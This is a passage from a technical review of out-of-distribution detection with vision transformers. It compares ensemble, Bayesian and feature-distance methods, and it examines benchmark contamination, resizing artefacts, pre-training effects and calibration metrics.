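Mühlematter and colleagues attribute their results to diversity among the ensemble members. On the skin-lesion dataset, the LoRA members predicted different classes more often than the members of the full ensemble did, and the LoRA members' largest weight changes pointed in almost unrelated directions. However, this analysis used in-distribution test images. Detection requires members to disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so extra disagreement on familiar images makes the two harder to separate.

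### Ensembles of pruned attention heads

Hydra Ensembles, a method by Gabetni and colleagues, makes its members by removing different attention heads from copies of one pre-trained transformer. In the main image experiments, each of three copies keeps an average of 8 of the 12 heads per layer for ImageNet, or about 10 for CIFAR-100, and is then fine-tuned separately. The method then merges the three into one network, where each member keeps its own heads and the two-layer networks that follow attention are averaged across members.

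With 16-bit arithmetic, the merged network took 1.07 times as long to run as a single ViT. Gabetni and colleagues saw no loss in classification or detection performance from averaging the two-layer networks, although averaging could make the ensemble members more alike.

The heads are chosen in one of two ways. Taylor pruning estimates how much the loss would change without each head and removes the heads with the smallest effect. The circuit method uses a validation set of noisy or otherwise uncertain data to find heads that matter for uncertainty. The results below are percentages averaged over the OpenOOD datasets.

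| Model | ImageNet: AUROC | ImageNet: AUPR | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ViT-B/16 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 85.5 | 93.6 |
| Deep ensemble of 3 | 85.5 | 62.8 | 86.1 | 94.3 |
| One pruned model, Taylor | 84.4 | 59.5 | 88.8 | 95.0 |
| One pruned model, circuit | 85.7 | 62.4 | 89.8 | 95.2 |
| Hydra Ensemble, Taylor | 85.4 | 60.8 | 88.9 | 95.5 |
| Hydra Ensemble, circuit | 86.3 | 63.2 | 89.4 | 95.2 |

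The circuit version's AUROC was 0.8 points higher than the deep ensemble's on ImageNet and 3.4 points higher on CIFAR-100, although the deep ensemble classified more accurately on both. As with LoRA, most of the gain comes from a single modified network. On CIFAR-100, one pruned model chosen by the circuit method did slightly better than the ensemble of three, and ensembling added only 0.1 points to Taylor pruning. On ImageNet, ensembling added 0.6 points to the circuit method and 1.0 to Taylor pruning.

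The circuit method also selects heads for detection using validation data, which gives it information that the deep ensemble lacks. The Taylor version is the fairer comparison. On ImageNet, its AUROC was within 0.2 points of the deep ensemble's and its AUPR was 2 points lower. On CIFAR-100, it scored higher than the deep ensemble on both metrics.

Pruning can also improve the average while making the harder cases worse. Before fine-tuning, pruning with the circuit method raised AUROC on CIFAR-100's far-OOD datasets from 84.4% to 86.6% but lowered it on near-OOD data from 89.6% to 87.4%. The unpruned model's overall average of 85.5% is consistent with averaging over four far-OOD datasets and one near-OOD dataset, so it mostly reflects far-OOD performance.

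### Why posterior samples may agree on unfamiliar images

These results raise the question of whether disagreement contributes much to detection. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that there is no general reason to expect that it does. Posterior samples disagree on an unfamiliar input only if the prior includes functions that fit the training data but differ at that input, so a better approximation of the posterior cannot create disagreement that the prior rules out.

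Their simplest counterexample has only two hypotheses, which give different predictions for every image. For instance, suppose one hypothesis always gives class A a probability of 0.9, the other always gives it 0.1, and both are equally likely before training. After ten training labels, nine of them A, the first hypothesis is $9^8$, or about 43 million, times as probable as the second. Almost every posterior sample is then the first hypothesis, so the samples agree on all images, including out-of-distribution ones.

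Neural networks can represent far more functions than this, but the prior still determines how much weight each one gets. A network with random weights approaches a GP as its layers become infinitely wide, and its architecture determines the kernel. D'Angelo and Henning used this result to calculate exact posteriors, so poor approximation can't explain what they found. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the function values.

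An RBF kernel suited detection because its posterior variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the data density. With the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network, the prior variance changes with the input, and the similarities did not behave like a measure of distance. On data from two Gaussian clusters, the ReLU kernel's uncertainty followed the data less closely than the RBF kernel's. Finite-width networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method, showed similar patterns.

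A one-weight model shows how this can happen. Let $f(x)=wx$ with a standard normal prior on $w$, and take training inputs at −3 and 3 with a noise variance of 0.1. The posterior variance at $x$ is $x^2/181$, which is 0.05 at the training inputs and 0 at $x=0$, where there are no data. All functions of this form pass through the origin, so every sample is 0 there. In the earlier example with the same inputs, the RBF kernel gives almost the full prior variance at $x=0$.

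D'Angelo and Henning also examined images, using pairs of MNIST digits as the classes and 1,000 training images per pair. They compared the most uncertain test digit with the least uncertain clothing image from FashionMNIST, and the digit had much higher uncertainty under an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. This shows that the posterior does not guarantee higher uncertainty for out-of-distribution images, but it does not show how well the posterior separates the two datasets overall.

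A suitable prior can restore the link between uncertainty and distance from the training data. Networks with cosine activations have a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and their uncertainty also rose away from the data. But a prior that suits detection may generalise less well. On data from a periodic function, a periodic kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. The periodic kernel also stayed confident far from the data, because it implies that the pattern continues. That confidence is justified if the pattern does continue, but it makes the model useless for detecting inputs outside the training range.

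There is also evidence that Bayesian networks can detect OOD inputs well. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) reports that a Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty was about as sensitive to OOD inputs as a generative adversarial network's discriminator of similar complexity. Such a discriminator learns to tell real data from generated data. The experiment used a dataset with a known generating function. The result is compatible with the objection of D'Angelo and Henning, who argue only that Bayesian inference does not guarantee good detection.

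The objection also applies to ensembles of pre-trained ViTs. Their members start from the same weights, so pre-training and the choice of which weights to adjust determine much of what a prior would. LoRA and head pruning change which functions the members can represent, and this could affect detection even when the members' predictions hardly differ.

### A test with small training sets

The disagreement argument should be easiest to confirm when training data are scarce, because more functions fit a small dataset. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this with mean-field inference and 500 posterior samples per image. They used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, for MNIST and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, but no transformer. For LeNet-5, they multiplied the KL divergence by 0.1, which weakens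 the regularization that causes underfitting.

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over four OOD datasets for each ID dataset. The first two scores come from an ordinary network and the last three from a Bayesian one.

| ID dataset and training images | Entropy of one network | Largest logit of one network | Predictive entropy | Largest average logit | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
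| MNIST, 1,000 | 73.3 | 50.4 | 91.8 | 93.5 | 90.4 |
| MNIST, 5,000 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 68.7 |

On MNIST, the Bayesian network was a much better detector than the ordinary network. With 5,000 training images, its AUROC using predictive entropy was 16 points higher, but the two networks' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, so higher accuracy explains little of the gain. Mutual information, which measures only disagreement, did almost as well as predictive entropy, as expected from the argument. But the ordinary network was a weak baseline. With 500 training images, its AUROC against Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, was 14.5%, so it was more confident about unfamiliar characters than about digits. Testing an ensemble of ordinary networks would have shown whether the gain requires Bayesian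 training.

The CIFAR-10 experiment is closer to how people use ViTs, because both networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. Predictive entropy improved on the ordinary network by less than one point, and mutual information was far worse than either. For detecting images of textures, mutual information had an AUROC of 56.4%, compared with 96.9% for predictive entropy. The best score used the average logits, which do not measure disagreement.

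Raina and Schmah attribute the poor result for mutual information to the prior. They used a single Gaussian per weight, informed by the pre-trained values, on CIFAR-10 and a more flexible mixture of two Gaussians on MNIST. Their explanation fits D'Angelo and Henning's argument, and a prior that keeps every sample close to the pre-trained network could produce near-copies whose predictions rarely differ. But the two experiments also differ in dataset, architecture and pre-training. Isolating the effect of the prior would require training the same pre-trained network on the same images under both priors.

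## How the test dataset changes the result

An AUROC describes a detector on one pair of datasets, so the same detector gets a different AUROC on a different OOD dataset. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested one model on four OOD datasets. The model combines a ResNet-50, which turns the image into features, with a ViT-B/16, which processes them as tokens. Fort and colleagues started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which has 21,843 classes, and fine-tuned the model on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROC in percent for Mahalanobis distance in the feature space and for maximum softmax probability.

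| OOD dataset | CIFAR-100 as ID: Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 as ID: softmax | CIFAR-10 as ID: Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 as ID: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | 96.2 | 92.1 | 98.5 | 97.8 |
| Textures | 99.0 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | 97.8 | 97.2 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 94.0 | 88.4 | 98.5 | 97.1 |

With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the softmax AUROC ranges from 88.4% to 97.2%, depending only on the OOD images. The false alarm rates differ more. At the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images, Mahalanobis distance flags 4% of CIFAR-100 images when the OOD dataset is Textures and 29% when it is Places365.

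Mahalanobis distance performs best on all eight pairs, but its lead varies from 0.4 to 5.6 points. Researchers who tested only on SVHN would conclude that feature distance adds little. The datasets' order of difficulty also depends on the score. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, SVHN is the easiest for softmax confidence, while Textures is the easiest for Mahalanobis distance.

Fort and colleagues also report AUPR, but their figures for the two scores do not seem comparable. They say that OOD images are the positive class, yet the softmax AUPR for CIFAR-100 against Places365 is 39.6%. Places365 has far more test images than CIFAR-100, so even a random score would have a higher AUPR if OOD images were the positive class. The softmax figures were probably computed with ID images as positive.

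### Similar classes and different styles

*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near-OOD datasets as those that differ from the ID data only in their classes, and far-OOD datasets as those that also have an obvious difference in style. A high far-OOD score may therefore be partly due to the difference in style.

The near-OOD and far-OOD labels do not always match the measured difficulty. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes Places365 as semantically distant from CIFAR-100, but in the table above this far-OOD dataset is harder to detect than CIFAR-10, a near-OOD one. Fort and colleagues cite earlier work by Winkens and colleagues, who measured how readily a classifier confuses two sets of classes and also found Places365 to be one of the harder datasets. A likely reason is that its content overlaps with CIFAR-100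 classes such as forest, mountain and sea. The unpruned ViT-B/16 of Gabetni and colleagues also did worse on the far-OOD datasets for CIFAR-100 than on near-OOD data.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no class names in common, but some of their images show the same kinds of object. Fort and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 images that their CIFAR-100 model scored as most in-distribution. These included a fox labelled "cat", a kangaroo labelled "deer" and a tractor labelled "truck". Fox, kangaroo and tractor are all CIFAR-100 classes, so the detector was right to accept these images, but each one counts as an error in the benchmark. Other cases are ambiguous. The CIFAR-10 class "automobile" contains many vans, which also appear in the CIFAR-100 class "bus", and the CIFAR-10 class "truck" resembles the CIFAR-100 class "pickup truck".

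One of the paper's authors also tried the task by hand, picking out the CIFAR-10 images from a mixture of 3,780 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The AUROC was 95.9%, compared with 98.5% for the model when CIFAR-10 was the ID dataset. Each click was a yes-or-no decision, so the human AUROC is the average of the share of CIFAR-10 images selected and the share of CIFAR-100 images left unselected. A person who could give degrees of confidence might score higher, so the comparison doesn't show that the model is better than a person.

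Every OOD dataset in the table is easier to detect when the ID dataset is CIFAR-10 than when it is CIFAR-100. The model classified 98.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 91.7% of CIFAR-100 images, so it was probably uncertain about fewer of the CIFAR-10 images, which could otherwise be mistaken for OOD.

### Resolution and resizing

CIFAR and SVHN images are 32 pixels wide, but LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images are larger, so researchers crop or resize them before testing. Either step can change an image in ways unrelated to its class. Tack and co-authors reported in 2020 that the commonly used resized LSUN images contain artefacts that can make them easier to detect as out-of-distribution.

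Resizing can produce artefacts that differ between datasets. Reducing a photograph from 256 to 32 pixels in width replaces each block of 64 pixels with one. If fine texture makes neighbouring pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 16 grey levels, averaging each block reduces the standard deviation to 2, while keeping one pixel from each block leaves it at 16. When one dataset has been resized by averaging and the other by keeping single pixels, a score that responds to pixel noise could separate them without using any information about what the images show.

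This weakens some of the results in earlier sections. Two of the four OOD datasets in the SCGPT comparison were versions of LSUN. Image processing could also partly explain why ODIN missed far fewer LSUN images than SVHN images in the test by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. Resizing both datasets with the same program and repeating the test would show how much the processing contributed.

Drawing both sets of classes from one source also avoids the problem. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes two such sets. ImageNet-10 imitates the class mix of CIFAR-10 with high-resolution photographs, and ImageNet-20 contains 20 other classes with similar meanings. The detector can't rely on low resolution or a change of source to tell these two sets apart.

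### ID objects in ImageNet's OOD datasets

Many OOD datasets for ImageNet contain images of objects from the ID classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) visually checked 400 random images from each of the most common OOD datasets. It counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, even in the background.

OOD test datasets can be contaminated with ID images in two ways. Sometimes a whole class overlaps with an ID class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, the label is unrelated to any ID class, but the image contains an ID object. For example, images of table knives often include a plate, and "striped" images in Textures often show a zebra.

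The first column below gives the share $p$ of each supposed OOD dataset that was found to be ID images. The other two columns give limits for an ideal detector that scores every true OOD image higher than any ID image, and scores the contaminating images like ordinary ID ones. Its AUROC is $1-p/2$, because it separates the contaminating images from ID images no better than chance. When the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, the detector also accepts a share $0.95p$ of the supposed OOD dataset.

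| OOD dataset | Images with ID objects | AUROC of an ideal detector | FPR95 of an ideal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70% | 57% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79% | 40% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87% | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 90% | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 98% | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 99% | 2% |

A detector can exceed these AUROCs only by treating images with ID objects as less familiar than ordinary ID images, so the tests favour classifiers that fail to recognise those objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox, an OOD animal, with oranges, an ID class, in the background. A ViT confidently recognised the oranges, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct detection.

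Removing the contaminated images lowered a ViT's FPR95 more with Mahalanobis distance, the stronger score, than with maximum softmax probability. On Places, FPR95 fell by 26.3 points with Mahalanobis distance and by 19.6 with maximum softmax probability. On Species, a set of wildlife photographs, it fell by 33.2 and 25.6 points, respectively. Contamination had therefore made the advantage of Mahalanobis distance look smaller than it was. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images that contained ID objects.

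*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) corrects some earlier weaknesses. It puts more emphasis on near-OOD data, because most OOD datasets in the literature are far-OOD. Unlike the first version, it keeps the OOD images for training, validation and testing strictly separate. Its six benchmarks include a new one with 200 ImageNet classes and "full-spectrum" tests, where the ID images also include altered versions of the known classes. However, its near-OOD group for ImageNet consists of SSB-hard and NINCO. If 41.6% of SSB-hard images contain ID objects and no NINCO images do, even an ideal detector would average an AUROC of about 90%.

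### NINCO and the ranking of methods

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid contamination. It contains 5,879 images in 64 classes, which they chose to be varied and difficult. They inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed, or might have shown, an ID object. More than half of the classes come from Species, and others include foods and household objects.

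The NINCO evaluation covered 11 detection scores, none of them Bayesian. The table gives the AUROC for six of these, in percent and averaged over the 64 classes, for two ViT-B models with 384-pixel images. One model was pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, and the other was trained only on ImageNet-1K.

| Score | With pre-training | Without pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 95.0 | 86.5 |
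| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| ViM | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Energy | 92.7 | 84.2 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.2 | 81.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.9 | 79.7 |

Relative Mahalanobis distance starts with the Mahalanobis distance to a class and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes, which removes variation common to every class. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie outside the main directions of the training features. The nearest-neighbour score, which is the distance to nearby training images in feature space, does worse than softmax confidence on both models.

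The rankings of methods and models both change with the test dataset. For the pre-trained ViT, ViM had the lowest average FPR95 on the older, contaminated datasets. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance came first and relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second. With softmax confidence, ViTs pre-trained on CLIP's image-text task were the best detectors on the older datasets, but the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B did better on NINCO. In the results for GP output layers, LRFormer had a higher AUPR than SNGP on CIFAR-100 against SVHN but a lower one against CIFAR-10.

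An average over NINCO also hides large differences between classes. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the best detector, Mahalanobis distance on a pre-trained ViT, also accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as ID. The classifier often labelled them as sea lions, which are an ID class. The detector accepted 91% of cat-faced spiders, which resemble barn spiders. Less excusably, it accepted 84% of doughnuts, many of which the classifier labelled as bagels.

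Images that look very different from the training data are not always easy to detect. Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of simple synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones, which a camera might produce if it failed or something covered the lens. They count a detector as failing a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. ViM is among the best scores on natural photographs, but on a pre-trained ViT it accepted every white image and 46% of the grey ones. Mahalanobis distance rejected all the black, white and grey images on the same ViT but accepted all of them on a pre-trained ConvNeXt.

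Some datasets are difficult partly because of how researchers selected the images. ImageNet-O consists of 2,000 images to which a ResNet-50 gave confident ID labels, so detecting them with softmax confidence is especially hard for similar networks. Its difficulty for a ViT depends on whether the ViT makes the same mistakes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions* describes ImageNet-OOD, a manually selected set of 31,807 images in 637 classes. The benchmark *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from the ImageNet-1K validation set, which should remove most differences in source and processing between the ID and OOD images.

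### Separating pre-training from the detection score

Fort and colleagues report that pre-trained transformers raised the best AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from about 85% to 96.2%. The best result used Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-ViT hybrid, while a plain ViT-B/16 reached 95.5%. The 85% comes from an earlier model with a different design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training.

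Their other experiments help separate the causes. All the models in the next table were pre-trained and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset. The last three columns are percentages.

| Pre-trained model | Accuracy | AUROC: Mahalanobis | AUROC: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (BiT) | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| Wide ResNet-101 (BiT) | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
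| ViT-B/16 | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained without labels | 89.0 | 88.8 | 81.3 |

Pre-training on a large dataset is not enough, because the ResNet-50 was also pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and reached only 81.7%. Accuracy does not explain the gap either, since the wide ResNet-101 was slightly more accurate than the ViT but had an AUROC more than five points lower. MLP-Mixer, which processes patches without attention, came within 0.2 points of the ViT with Mahalanobis distance, so attention is not essential to the improvement.

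The ViTs in the last two rows had similar accuracy, but the one pre-trained with labels had an AUROC about four points higher with Mahalanobis distance and more than seven points higher with softmax confidence. Its features probably separated the classes more clearly, although the two models' pre-training may also differ in other ways.

The NINCO results show the effect of pre-training more directly, because they include the same ViT architecture with and without it. Pre-training raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by 8.5 points and that of softmax confidence by 5.8. With pre-training, softmax confidence reached 87.2%, almost the same as the best score without pre-training. Part of the gain comes from better classification, since accuracy also rose from 81.1% to 86.0%. Across all the models that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, softmax detection improved roughly in line with accuracy,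 but this relation disappeared when they used each model's best score. Most models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K gained more from using their features than other models did.

Image resolution had a smaller effect. Reducing the input of the pre-trained ViT from 384 to 224 pixels lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on NINCO from 95.0% to 94.0%, and accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%.

The training recipe can matter more than the amount of data. DeiT3 has the same architecture as a ViT but a different recipe. With pre-training on ImageNet-21K and 384-pixel images, DeiT3-B was more accurate than the ordinary ViT-B (86.7% against 86.0%), but its AUROC on NINCO was 89.7% with Mahalanobis distance and only 74.9% with energy. Pre-training did not improve DeiT3-B's AUROC with softmax confidence, which was 81.1% with pre-training and 81.7% without it.

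Kuang and Wong (2026), in *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, found a similar contrast in smaller models. They used softmax confidence, ImageNet as the ID dataset and AUPR with OOD as the positive class. Pre-training on the larger collection, which they call ImageNet-22k, raised the ViT's average AUPR over five OOD datasets by 7.6 points but lowered DeiT3's by 3.3. The two DeiT3 models also differed in data augmentation and training length, so the extra data may not have caused the drop.

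The main experiment tested quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that the network can run on smaller devices. Reducing weights and activations to 4 bits lowered AUPR by 15.0 points for the ViT with the larger pre-training set and by 9.5 for the ViT trained only on ImageNet-1K, which shrank the first model's advantage from 7.6 points to 2.1. For DeiT3, the corresponding losses were 19.2 and 12.0 points. A detection score measured at full precision may therefore not hold for the compressed model that runs on a device.

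### Are classes seen in pre-training still out-of-distribution?

Under the usual definition, a class counts as OOD if it has no label in the fine-tuning data, even if the model saw it during pretraining. A good score on such a class may show that the model has kept a distinction it learned in pretraining, not that it can detect something new. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that earlier researchers raised this problem for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, since many CIFAR-100 classes also appear in ImageNet-21K.

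NINCO allows a partial test of whether pre-training helps only by showing the network the OOD classes in advance, because 55 of its classes overlap with ImageNet-21K classes and nine do not. If that were the only reason, pre-training should not help with the other nine. The table gives the average FPR95 for the ViT-B with 384-pixel images, as the percentage of OOD images accepted as in-distribution.

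| Classes and score | Without pre-training | With pre-training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 overlapping, Mahalanobis | 60.6 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| 9 others, Mahalanobis | 56.6 | 31.7 | 24.9 |
| 55 overlapping, softmax | 69.4 | 51.1 | 18.3 |
| 9 others, softmax | 70.0 | 56.5 | 13.5 |

Pre-training helped with both groups. For both scores, the reduction on the nine other classes was about three quarters as large as on the overlapping ones, so most of the benefit does not seem to depend on having seen the OOD classes. Earlier exposure may still contribute, because all 11 scores for this ViT improved more on the overlapping classes. But nine classes are a small sample, and the two groups differ in difficulty. ConvNeXt-B with Mahalanobis distance showed the opposite pattern, with reductions of 14.2 points on the overlapping classes and 28.3 on the others. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude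 that overlap makes no substantial difference.

Pre-training a model on a class does not guarantee that the detector will flag that class either. A ViT that classifies images into the ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of the Galápagos fur seals as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. Yet the detector that used a pre-trained ViT fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K accepted almost all of them as in-distribution. Fine-tuning may have removed the distinction between the two animals, or the Mahalanobis distance may not have reflected it.

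Kuang and Wong's experiment with ImageNet-O is a stricter test because the larger pre-training set contains those images, so they expected the pre-trained models to separate them better from the ID data. But at 4 bits, DeiT3 did worse with the larger pre-training set than without it, much as it did on the other datasets.

Deliberately exposing a model to the OOD classes can have a large effect on detection. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned their hybrid model on CIFAR-100, then trained a new final layer on the CIFAR-100 data plus one labelled image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They based the detection score on the total probability of the CIFAR-100 classes. AUROC rose from 96.2% to 98.7% with one image per class and to 99.5% with ten. Without the fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, one image per class gave only 88.7%.

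Giving a detector the names of the out-of-distribution classes can be enough to raise its AUROC. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written labels, so Fort and colleagues could test it without training images from either dataset. With only the CIFAR-100 names, its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images was 69.5%. Adding the CIFAR-10 names as alternative labels raised it to 94.7%. For SVHN images, adding the word "number" raised it from 93.1% to 99.7%. Such a detector is useful when operators know what unfamiliar objects to expect, but its AUROC is little evidence of how well it would detect objects that nobody anticipated.

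### Feature distance and Bayesian methods on pre-trained ViTs

The fairest comparison would apply a Bayesian score and a feature-distance score to the same pre-trained ViT and the same OOD images. Neither Fort et al. nor Bitterwolf et al. included a Bayesian score, so their results allow only an indirect comparison.

Replacing softmax confidence with Mahalanobis distance raised AUROC by 3.6 points for a plain ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and by 7.8 points for the pre-trained ViT-B on NINCO, without retraining either model. The deep ensemble of Gabetni and colleagues gained at most about one point over a single ViT. These gains are not strictly comparable because the OOD datasets and starting weights differed. Still, they suggest that a Bayesian method for pre-trained ViTs should have to outperform Mahalanobis distance as well as softmax confidence.

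Mahalanobis distance does not work equally well on every model. On a ResNet-50 without extra pre-training, its AUROC on NINCO was 75.8%, compared with 81.5% for softmax confidence. Relative Mahalanobis distance was more dependable and reached 85.0% on the same network, although it failed several of the synthetic tests on most models.

*PViT* (Zhang, Chen and Mihaylova, 2024) detects OOD images by comparing two sets of predictions. A classifier already trained on the ID data predicts the class probabilities for an image. A learned projection turns these probabilities into an extra token, which a ViT processes together with the image patches to make its own prediction. The detection score combines the ViT's energy with a measure of how closely the two predictions agree, since they should agree more closely on ID images than on OOD ones. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report reductions in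 FPR95 of up to 20% and increases in AUROC of up to 7% over the best baseline. These are maximum gains, so they do not show how much the method helps on a typical OOD dataset.

Comparisons between papers are even less reliable when the starting models differ. With softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the ViT-B/16 of Fort and colleagues had an AUROC 16 points higher than the less accurate single ViT of Mühlematter and colleagues. This gap is more than twice LoRA-Ensemble's improvement over the single ViT.

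## Calibration and the reliability of detectors

A detector can work even when its probabilities are wrong, as long as it ranks OOD images as more uncertain than ID ones. Papers on Gaussian process (GP) attention still tend to report calibration and detection together. Chen and Li, for example, present OOD detection as a further test of SGPA's uncertainty estimates. The link between calibration and detection matters in practice because developers can measure calibration on labelled ID images but rarely have examples of the unfamiliar images a system will be given.

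### Two measures of calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence, meaning its top class probability, is 80%. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\big|.$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses the probability that the model gave to the true label of each image:

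$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac1n\sum_i\log p(y_i|x_i).$$

Suppose a two-class model makes ten predictions, which fall into two bins.

| Images | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15, and NLL is 0.57 nats. If the confidence in the bottom row rises to 0.99 while the labels stay the same, ECE rises to 0.195 and NLL to 0.76. NLL is so sensitive to confident mistakes because the single error in that row now contributes 4.6 of the 7.6 nats summed over the ten images.

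ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. The model is underconfident in the top row and overconfident in the bottom one, so the two gaps partly cancel if a single bin holds all ten images. ECE then falls from 0.15 to 0.05 for the original predictions, and from 0.195 to 0.005 for the more confident ones. NLL doesn't use bins, but it depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can have a lower NLL simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

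### Three properties that can come apart

Calibration on ID images, calibration on corrupted images and a high AUROC do not guarantee one another. A classifier for ten equally common classes could give every class a probability of 0.1 for every image. Its 10% confidence would match its accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, so its ECE would be 0. But every image would have the same entropy, so its AUROC would be 0.5. Conversely, if a two-class network has a perfect AUROC, multiplying its logits by ten preserves the order of the images, and therefore the AUROC, but moves almost every confidence close to 1, regardless of accuracy.

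Good calibration on clean images does not guarantee good calibration on corrupted ones either. For example, a model that is always 80% confident is well calibrated on clean images if it is right on 80% of them, but it is overconfident on corrupted images if it is right on only 60% of those.

Two of the models that Chen and Li trained on CIFAR-100 without data augmentation show that the three properties do not always occur together. One uses a last-layer Laplace approximation and the other SGPA. The corrupted test set, CIFAR-100-C, contains CIFAR-100 images with noise, blur and other damage at five levels of severity.

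| | Last-layer Laplace | SGPA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean images | 50.8% | 53.0% |
| ECE, clean images | 0.168 | 0.173 |
| ECE, most severe corruption | 0.143 | 0.396 |
| AUROC against CIFAR-10 | 0.630 | 0.671 |
| AUROC against SVHN | 0.673 | 0.645 |
| AUROC against mini-ImageNet | 0.692 | 0.691 |

The two models are about equally well calibrated on clean images, but on the most corrupted ones SGPA's ECE is nearly three times as high. This difference does not carry over to detection, where each model is clearly better on one dataset and they tie on the third. The Laplace model's low ECE on corrupted images probably comes from underconfidence. If a model's confidence is too low on clean images, a fall in accuracy can bring its accuracy closer to its confidence. On the corrupted images, the Laplace model's NLL reached only 3.89, less than the 4.61 of uniform guessing among 100 classes,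 while SGPA's reached 7.63.

On unaugmented CIFAR-10, the best calibrated single model was the one trained with mean-field variational inference. The AUROC columns below give the OOD dataset.

| Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel attention, no uncertainty method | 78.1% | 1.34 | 0.208 | 0.721 | 0.748 | 0.733 |
| Mean-field inference | 72.0% | 0.80 | 0.033 | 0.718 | 0.706 | 0.753 |
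| Last-layer Laplace | 77.5% | 0.72 | 0.071 | 0.723 | 0.760 | 0.786 |
| SGPA | 77.9% | 0.70 | 0.059 | 0.750 | 0.720 | 0.750 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.4% | 0.69 | 0.050 | 0.776 | 0.782 | 0.801 |

Mean-field inference cut ECE to a sixth of the plain model's value, but its AUROC was lower than the plain model's against SVHN, about the same against CIFAR-100 and higher only against mini-ImageNet. Over six detection tasks, three with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and three with CIFAR-100, its average AUROC rank was 7.0, the worst of eight methods. Yet it was the best calibrated single model on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so good calibration on clean and corrupted images was not enough for good detection.

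This comparison does not isolate the effect of calibration, because the mean-field model was six points less accurate than the plain one, and lower accuracy tends to hurt detection. But the result agrees with earlier findings. *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) cites large-scale evaluations in which networks trained with variational inference were often overconfident on OOD inputs.

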